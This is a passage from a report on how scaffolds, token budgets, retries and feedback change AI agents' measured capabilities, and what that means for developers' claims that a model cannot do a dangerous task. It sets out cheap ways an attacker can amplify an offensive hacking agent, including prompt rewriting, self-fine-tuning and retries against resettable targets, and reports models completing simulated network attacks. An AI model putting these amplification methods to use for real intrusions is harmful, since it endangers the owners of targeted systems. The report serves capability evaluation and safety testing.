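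Tools also made no visible difference on a SecureBio test of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, where being able to run code is not much help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, and about 68% without it.

None of these results shows how much design software helps, since that would require the same model to attempt the same design task with and without it. The scores also cover only work on a computer, not making or testing a protein in a laboratory. But the rebuilding test matters for how an attestation defines its limits. A developer might attest that a model cannot carry out a certain design task "without specialist software", and the agent builder might in good faith add only a shell and a folder of scientific papers. If the model can use a paper to rebuild a program with most of the original's performance, that condition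 may no longer hold, even though nobody installed the program.

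## What a multi-step scaffold adds when the model stays the same

A scaffold can change an agent's results without giving the model any new tool. It controls when the model plans, how much of its earlier work it sees again, and whether anything checks an answer before the run ends. Incalmo combined these choices with new high-level actions, so its success on 37 of 40 networks doesn't show how much the choices themselves contributed. Several comparisons from 2026 hold the model fixed and vary mainly the scaffold. In some, the scaffold made no measurable difference, and in one it raised a model's score from middling to nearly perfect.

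### Three designs

The simplest common design, ReAct, is the single loop from the log-file example with some written reasoning before each command. The loop makes the model less likely to guess at something it could look up, and it lets the model change its approach when half the files turn out to be compressed. But the goal sits at the top of a growing transcript, and after thirty commands the model may lose track of it and report the account with the most failed logins in the whole year instead of in March.

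A planner-executor scaffold splits the work in two. The model first writes a plan without access to tools. The scaffold then puts the plan in a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. For the log files, the plan might be to unpack them, keep only the March entries, count failures for each account and return the bare account name. The plan helps keep the model from drifting from the goal or forgetting the required format. But the model writes it before seeing any of the files, and in the strict version of the design it cannot revise the plan if an assumption turns out to be wrong.

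The third design adds a rater. A planner lists the next few steps, an actor carries them out with tools and proposes an answer, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason so the planner can revise the plan. The rater's check guards against submitting a wrong or badly formatted answer, such as the count for the whole year. But when one model fills all three roles under different instructions, the rater may miss the same errors as the actor.

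Real products mix these designs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and cites a parallel study of thirteen, which found that most combine several kinds of loop. A bare attestation that the developer tested the model "as an agent" therefore omits most of what a reader needs.

### Starace's comparison on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran all three designs on five models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the short answers. Starace used 139 questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each, and published predictions before collecting the data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding runs affected by a particular software fault.

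| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner, then executor | Planner, actor and rater | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4 | 24.5 | 50.7 | 26.2 |
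| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 69.4 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 77.9 | 5.8 |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus on Level 2, excludes runs that hit a software fault. In 314 runs, all using Anthropic models in the two designs with a planner, Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the testing software could not handle. Counting these runs as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points. The fault arose after the software had trimmed earlier web pages from the transcript, so it probably affected long runs on harder questions. Excluding these runs therefore favours the planning designs, but counting them all as wrong penalises those designs for a software fault. The true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

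The ReAct baseline had a web browser that kept its state from page to page, while the two planning designs had a search tool and a text editor, so some of Opus's 28-point difference may come from the tools. Only the two planning designs had the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by 1 point. That difference, like those for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, was too small to distinguish from chance. But Haiku scored 26 points higher on Level 2 with the rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it. On this evidence, how the work is organised matters a great deal for some models, even with the same tools, and the best design for one may be a poor choice for another.

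More computation doesn't explain the gains. On Level 2, the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the design with a rater and 6.4 for the planner and executor, and they also wrote more text. After a failed tool call, the ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the planning designs. Starace suggests that a rater may catch such errors, or that a written plan may still be usable after a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

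Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. A statistical test confirmed that the effect differs between models, but not in the predicted direction. Among Anthropic's models, the gap on Level 1 shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest model, was the most sensitive. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or that Opus may have had too little left to gain on Level 1 for a gap to appear.

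Two other predictions did not fully hold. The first was that the design with a rater would beat ReAct on Level 2, but it clearly did so only for the Anthropic models. The second was that planning ahead would help with questions that came with documents. It did not, although there were only 16 such questions.

This is a preprint by a single author, and it needs replication. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the missing ones involved Anthropic models. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the published plan called for leaving it on. The gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, because a model that reasons at length before acting already does some of what the planner does. The answers to the questions are public, so some models may have memorised them.

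### Coding agents

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) found much smaller differences in success. The study ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding agents on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes for each run. The agents solved between 48% and 50% of the tasks with Qwen, and between 38% and 46% with MiniMax. The largest difference within one model was 8 points, or four tasks, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

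Scaffolds normally differ in their instructions, but Vats and Golev gave all three agents nearly the same ones, including a shared playbook for debugging and testing. This may have narrowed the differences between the agents. The overall pass rate also averages over different kinds of tasks. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, the OpenHands agent solved 69% and the other two solved 38%.

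Token use varied far more. With Qwen, the OpenCode agent used about 1.15 million tokens for each task it solved, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000. The gap is probably real, but the 40-fold figure may overstate it. Goose's total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is hard to believe for an agent that resends its instructions and transcript to the model each time. Vats and Golev used each agent's own token count, and they list differences in counting among the possible causes of the gap.

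The agents also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong solutions or used up its turns. OpenCode more often ran out of time, and running out of time is weak evidence about the model's ability.

Older results suggest a larger scaffold effect, but they don't come from controlled comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six scaffolds. The lowest score is dated June 2024, when the model's first version was released, and Anthropic updated the model that October. Without that score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, so much of the 20-point spread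 may come from improvements to the model rather than from the scaffolds.

With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, an elaborate scaffold no longer added much on this benchmark. Scores across open scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and this row pools both models, with the lowest score coming from Opus 4. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell, and 77.6% with the much richer OpenHands. Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own scaffold.

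On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of command-line tasks, the same survey found that newer models' scores varied widely across scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. Each model's lowest score came from its developer's own coding agent, Claude Code or Gemini CLI. These are public leaderboard entries that may differ in prompts and budgets. Even so, they suggest that a developer who tests a model in its own product may not have found the model's best performance.

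### A forecast of the scaffold gap

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores under low elicitation, which used their own simple scaffold, and high elicitation, which used the best efforts of other groups on the public leaderboard. According to Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. The higher figure exceeds every score for that model in the survey by Guo and colleagues, so the survey didn't capture the full range of its scores.

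For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. Scores for Opus 4.5, which was available by then, provide a rough check. Its 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent is almost 23 points above the low forecast, and Anthropic's 80.9% is 6 points below the high one. The gap between the simple scaffold and the best one was therefore about 4 points, compared with 33 in the forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because mini-SWE-agent may be better than the simple scaffold in the forecast, and its run used extended thinking. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecast left out large increases in computation at the time of use.

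The error matters for the safety buffers that Buhl and colleagues proposed, which allow for a year of expected gains from scaffolding. A developer who relied on this forecast would have overestimated the gains from better scaffolds and greatly underestimated how well the next model would do in a plain scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 55% and 66% on Cybench, the security benchmark, but we can't check those forecasts in the same way with the survey's figures.

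### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A large recent gap between two scaffolds' scores came from a change in what the model could remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same games.

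In the first setup, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each request and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It can still manage if it takes good notes, but it has to work out again anything they leave out. The second setup, the Provider Adapter, preserves the private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window.

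The first scaffold's best score, 62.7%, came at maximum reasoning effort and the second's, 99.9%, at high effort, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, the second scaffold still scored 98.6%. At low effort, the first scored 17.5% and the second 98.0%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the second scaffold beat Astra at maximum effort in the first by 34 points. The second scaffold also used 49% fewer tokens on games that both solved, so its higher score didn't come from more computation.

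Other models show a similar pattern, though the evidence comes from companies describing their own products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's toolkit raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

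A test in ARC Prize's Standard harness supports only a weak claim that a model lacks a capability. If a developer had used such a test to claim that Astra could not solve these games, an agent builder could have disproved the claim by keeping the reasoning that the test discarded. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the harness, since giving every company the same minimal interface allows a fair ranking.

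ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, where it could write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board and searched for solutions. Because Astra supplied part of its own scaffold, an attestation limited to agents "without a search program" would have the same weakness as one limited to agents "without specialist software".

### Mythos and AISLE

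The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview is about whether its ability to find software flaws comes mainly from the model or from the system around it. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to a limited group, to find and patch flaws in critical software. In *The Jagged Frontier of AI Security*, the investor Tunguz reports second-hand that Mythos built attacks on its own and chained several flaws together to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of a machine. On that account, the ability comes mostly from the model.

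Fort, chief scientist at the security company AISLE, replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". AISLE showed flaws from Anthropic's announcement to small, cheap models with public weights, which recovered much of the same analysis. Tunguz reports that all eight models, including one with only 3.6 billion parameters, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it builds specialist systems, which it promotes in *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. Anthropic has an interest in the opposite conclusion because it sells access to its models.

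AISLE's small models had an easier task. A commenter in an online discussion of Fort's article (evelinag, 2026) quotes AISLE's caveat that it gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior". Finding the right function among thousands is a large part of the work. AISLE responds that a well-designed scaffold would supply this context anyway. That may be true, but its test of the small models didn't include such a scaffold.

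The missing step matters because models raise false alarms. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counts 18 correct detections out of 18, but also 12 false positives out of 18. At that error rate, a scaffold that passed 10,000 functions with no flaws to the models would get more than 6,000 false alarms. The rate is in dispute, since Tunguz cites a separate test of 25 models in which small open models did better on false positives than most of the leading ones. A scaffold could discard false alarms by trying each attack, as Naptime did, but the model would then have to write a working attack, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* argues is a different job from spotting the flaw.

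Fort has replied that critics confuse these "toy experiments" with AISLE's actual system. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, AISLE's side says its system found six confirmed flaws in the program curl after Mythos had scanned it and found one. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. These findings are better evidence than the small-model test, because the flaws were in real software and nobody pointed the system to them in advance. But they don't show how much of AISLE's success came from the system and how much from the model. Testing that would require running AISLE's system with several models, and Mythos in several scaffolds, on the same code.

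Whether an inability claim still holds once the model has a scaffold depends on which step the claim covers. If a small model fails to find a flaw in a whole codebase, AISLE's result is a good reason to doubt that it would still fail when a scaffold feeds it one function at a time. But AISLE's experiment gives no reason to doubt a claim that the model can't turn a known flaw into a working attack.

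### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A better scaffold adds little on tasks that a model has almost mastered. Opus gained almost nothing from one on the easier GAIA questions, and Opus 4.5 did nearly as well on SWE-bench Verified with a 100-line scaffold as with a full platform. This is partly because a model that already scores 83% can gain at most 17 points. It is also partly because newer models can do what a scaffold used to do for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, broke into some simulated networks without a custom toolkit.

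Harder tasks show no such trend. The gap for Opus on Level 2 was the largest in Starace's study, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 still separated scaffolds by around 20 points for models released in 2026. Astra was among the strongest models when its two scores differed by 37 points. As models improve, a plain scaffold catches up with an elaborate one on older tasks, but the gap reappears on tasks that were previously too hard for both. Developers make inability claims about these harder tasks.

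The kind of task matters as well as its difficulty. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two models in nine scaffolds with matched tools, step limits and time limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger model. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the nine scaffolds.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (DeepSearchQA) | 56.4% to 58.1% | 5.8% to 38.5% |
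| Conversations that require tools (τ-bench) | 35.3% to 84.7% | 15.7% to 63.5% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.0% to 76.5% | 40.7% to 54.3% |

On web research, the choice of scaffold made an enormous difference for the weaker model but hardly any for the stronger one. On the other two tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was about the same for both models. One scaffold, CrewAI, did unusually badly on the conversations, but without it the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol would still be 29 points. These gaps partly reflect how bad the worst scaffold is. For an inability claim, the relevant gap is between the scaffold the testers used and the best one available, which may be much smaller than the full range if they chose well.

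The same scaffold can help one model family and not another. In Starace's study, the rater helped all three Anthropic models on the harder questions, but Gemini did best without it and GPT-5.5's performance varied little. Barbaste and colleagues, however, describe a system that improves scaffolds automatically, and the scaffold it produced also worked with models from other families. A developer can't rule out a gain for its own model just because another developer's model gained nothing.

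### From benchmarks to dangerous tasks

None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability directly. Their tasks are mostly office questions, software repairs and games. The closest material is the six security tasks in the study by Vats and Golev, where the three agents solved between 8% and 17%, or one or two out of twelve runs each. That is far too few to compare scaffolds. (Whether a scaffold changes safety behaviour, such as how often a model refuses, is a separate question.)

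The sizes of the gaps don't carry over, because a scaffold's effect depends on how many steps a task has. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If a better scaffold raises the chance at each step to 0.9, the chance of finishing rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises success only from 80% to 90%. A modest gain at each step could therefore make a long attack that almost never works succeed about one time in eight. But if the model cannot do one of the steps at all, its chance of finishing stays at zero however much the scaffold improves the other nineteen.

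Testers can't tell from a score of zero alone whether a model barely started a task or nearly finished it. Wang and colleagues compared two runs, both scored zero, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to make an old program work with a newer software library. In one scaffold, the model issued six commands to look around and never began the repair. In another, it patched, built and installed the program and confirmed that an example worked, but ran out of time before the final tests.

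The results apply best to cyberattacks, which resemble the coding benchmarks in that an agent works at a command line, gets quick feedback and can often check whether a step worked. Incalmo's results on simulated networks support this. The results apply much less well to biological weapons. A planner can keep a long design project in order, but a rater can reject a bad design only if it can recognise one. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 poor at judging which technical details mattered, and adding a second copy of the same model as a rater is unlikely to fix that.

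## What larger token budgets and repeated attempts add

In the invented attestation about the practice network, each of the 50 runs had 2 million tokens and one submission. An agent uses up even that many tokens quickly because it re-reads the transcript at every step.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, and the model rereads the whole transcript at every step. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of about 2 million by step 44 and 10 million by step 100. An attack on a company network can easily take more than 44 commands, so a model that fails with a budget of 2 million tokens may only have run out of tokens before it could finish.

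### How a scaffold makes a large budget usable

Raising the token budget doesn't help if the agent can't use the extra tokens. By step 100 in this example, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long, which fills the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of some recent models. A simple scaffold has to stop there, so a budget of 50 million tokens would be no better than one of 10 million.

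A scaffold can get past this limit by compaction. When the transcript reaches a set length, the model summarizes its work so far, and the scaffold replaces the earlier steps with the summary. If the scaffold does this at 130,000 tokens and each summary takes 10,000, the same agent can take about 700 steps with 50 million tokens. The scaffold in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% condensed long conversations in a similar way.

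The scaffold also has to make the extra steps useful by returning error messages, so that the model can abandon a failing approach, and by letting it resubmit after a wrong answer. The model, in turn, has to handle long runs. Until late 2025, many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and a larger budget mostly meant that failed runs used more tokens.

### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

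The largest public comparison, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It combined three changes: budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, context compaction at 130,000 tokens, and up to 999 submissions. A run ended if the model kept submitting the same answer. The scaffold was otherwise a plain ReAct loop.

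Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks in this setup. Each model had ten runs per task. In five runs the scaffold reported whether a submission was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The researchers also reused AISI's results on two sets of cyberattack tasks, with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

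The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the largest one tested. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the total gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
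| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

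The score on Terminal-Bench rose by about 1 point with a budget only 1.4 times the usual one. Per tenfold increase in budget, that gain is close to the one on FrontierMath, while the gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench remain small. The last column is rough because the researchers had to estimate some of the usual budgets from time and turn limits. The two gains of about 12 points are also uncertain, because the reported spread around each is nearly as large as the gain itself and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks.

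Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attributed this mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently from run to run. The newer models did not reliably need fewer tokens. A budget large enough to test last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, and a developer who keeps the old limit for consistency will underestimate the new model's capabilities more than the old one's.

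Readers often can't check this. McFadyen and colleagues searched 61 sources for how others had run these tests. Of those sources, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not state how many submissions the model could make.

### The slope at the cap

A curve of success against budget shows whether the testers stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the cap:

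*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *y*(*b*) is the model's average score, in per cent, by the time it has used *b* tokens. The top of the fraction is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing this gain by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model's score rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the model would reach about 53% with 500 million tokens, but the rate may not continue, because the formula uses only the last doubling.

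McFadyen and colleagues count remaining growth as weak when the slope of the success rate is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were above that threshold at the cap of 50 million tokens. But the threshold is easy to exceed, because with five runs per task, one success adds 0.28 points, and two runs that first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to give a slope of about 1.9. So no model had clearly reached its limit, but some may have had little left to gain.

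The slope has a more serious weakness for inability claims. If a model never succeeds, *y* is zero at both budgets, so the slope is zero, just as it is for a model that has levelled off. But the model that never succeeded might have its first success at twice the larger budget. When a test has no successes, evidence about the effect of budget has to come from partial progress, such as how many steps of an attack the agent completed.

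### Cyberattack tasks at 50 million tokens

The strongest evidence that budget matters for dangerous tasks comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with the security company Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both old and new models did better with more budget, but the newer ones kept improving for longer and could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

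Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), so the success rate rises by about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, it would fall to zero at about 1 million tokens. A tester who stopped there would see no successes, although the model could succeed nearly a third of the time with 50 times the budget.

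The larger runs were not expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550. The total grows with the number of tasks, models and repeats, but for a company that sells a frontier model, cost is a poor reason to base a claim that its model lacks a capability on 2 million tokens per run.

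AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show that budget matters but too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It also cites METR results suggesting that the same growth may not hold for all software engineering, which is consistent with the flat result on SWE-Bench Pro.

AISI still uses a low token cap to compare models over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap the newest models succeed so often that the measure no longer works. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without it, the model solved the sixth every time as well. AISI acknowledges that capped results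 understate what each model can do, so they are poor support for a claim that a model lacks a capability.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), a paper from AISI and Irregular, uses longer tests in which an agent must chain many skills together. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent runs in a standard ReAct scaffold with common security tools, and compaction allows long runs to continue.

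In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies that its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further progress with larger budgets.

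Step counts record partial progress that a pass/fail score would miss. Opus 4.6 got halfway on average, but it would have scored zero if only complete attacks had counted.

Models completed more attacks in later tests. A newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 attacks in 10 attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as 3 in 10. Mythos Preview improved in a new version released under the same name, so an attestation that gives only the name doesn't identify which version the testers used.

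On this test, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to get further, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

The simulations are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This probably exaggerates both the overall success rate and the benefit of a large token budget. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens usually issues many more commands, and on a monitored network each command is another chance to be detected.

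### What an attacker can improve for $36

An attacker can use computing power in ways other than longer runs. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, all without help from human experts or a stronger model. Some work only when the attacker can reset the target or has many identical copies of it.

| What the attacker improves | How | Does it require a resettable target? |
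|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Run the agent again from the start until it succeeds | Yes |
| Length of an attempt | Allow more rounds of commands and results | No |
| Prompt | Have the model rewrite the task prompt after each failed attempt | Yes |
| Model | Fine-tune it on its own successes on practice tasks | No |
| Workflow | Have the model redesign its own scaffold, using practice tasks to compare designs | No |

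Wei and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with public weights, on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The researchers then gave the imagined attacker 8 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of under $36. Within that budget, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

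Rewriting the prompt worked best, because it let the agent learn from its failures instead of starting over each time. Fine-tuning helped even with only 33 successful runs. But longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them added less.

The 40% figure compares a single baseline attempt with success in any of several attempts, so part of the gain comes from trying again. The model was also much weaker than today's best, and the tasks were easy. I would not expect the same gain for a frontier model on a hard network.

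The more durable finding is that the attacker needed little money and no expertise. Four of the five methods also work without access to the model's weights, so a developer can't rule them out by keeping the weights private.

### Why retries and automatic checks matter

Hacking tasks suit this kind of improvement because the agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, for example by checking whether it has read the protected file. With a reliable check, the agent can discard a thousand failures and keep the one success, so the failures cost only money. If the target can also be reset, as with a program that the attacker has copied to a private machine, each attempt starts fresh. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords doesn't allow this, so Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for targets that can be reset and targets that can't.

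McFadyen and colleagues directly measured the effect of feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, the feedback had no statistically significant effect on success.

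Extra submissions and extra tokens also have separate effects. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points, while repeated submissions added 14.4. The test in the invented attestation allowed one submission per run, so an agent builder who allows several has changed the test conditions even if the token budget stays the same.

A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, so these gains assume that someone can pick out the correct answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone using an agent to design a biological weapon could not quickly tell which of its designs is right, because checking one takes slow laboratory work. Larger budgets will probably help less with weapon design than with hacking, though none of these studies tested this.

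Many short runs do not replace a long one. The 50 runs in the invented attestation used up to 100 million tokens in total, as much as a single run on The Last Ones, but none could make more progress than 2 million tokens allowed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, where each question stands alone, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and it began to help only when the total was close to the 10-million-token cap. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

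### Where more budget stops helping

Extra tokens do little for an agent that has missed the important clue. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared hacking tasks from Cybench with a defensive exercise in which the agent searches security logs to work out how an intrusion happened. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% of the hacking tasks counting only runs that cost up to $0.80, and 74.4% counting all runs up to the full limit of $2.10. On the defensive exercise, doubling the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

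Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents use the extra spending. In hacking, it lets them explore more and recover from false starts. In the log searches, it often went to further queries after the agent had overlooked the decisive field. The contrast doesn't always hold. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive exercise from spending above $0.80 but only 2.6 on the hacking tasks, most of which it solved cheaply. The defensive exercise is also old and public, and Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone, without looking at any logs.

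A larger token budget also doesn't help when the model refuses the task. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking tasks before calling any tool.

Some agents get stuck. Wei and colleagues saw theirs repeat the same command over and over, which more rounds could not fix. How a run ended can therefore help show whether the budget limited the agent. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, 34.5% of those on Terminal-Bench ended because the tokens ran out. On the other four benchmarks, between 92% and 100% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens might have helped some of the runs that ran out, but those stuck on the same answer needed a new idea, a better tool or a different scaffold.

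Irregular proposes choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget where this cost is lowest, because there they learn the most without overspending.

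The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker with little money would do, but it can be too low to support a claim that the model cannot do the task. Suppose 100 runs at $5 each produce 20 successes, and 100 runs at $10 each produce 25. The cost per success rises from $25 to $40, but the larger budget yields five more successes. An attacker who wants one particular target may be willing to pay the higher price. To support an inability claim, testers should keep raising the budget past the cheapest point until longer runs stop producing new successes or further progress.

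## Deciding whether the old claim still holds, and retesting the agent

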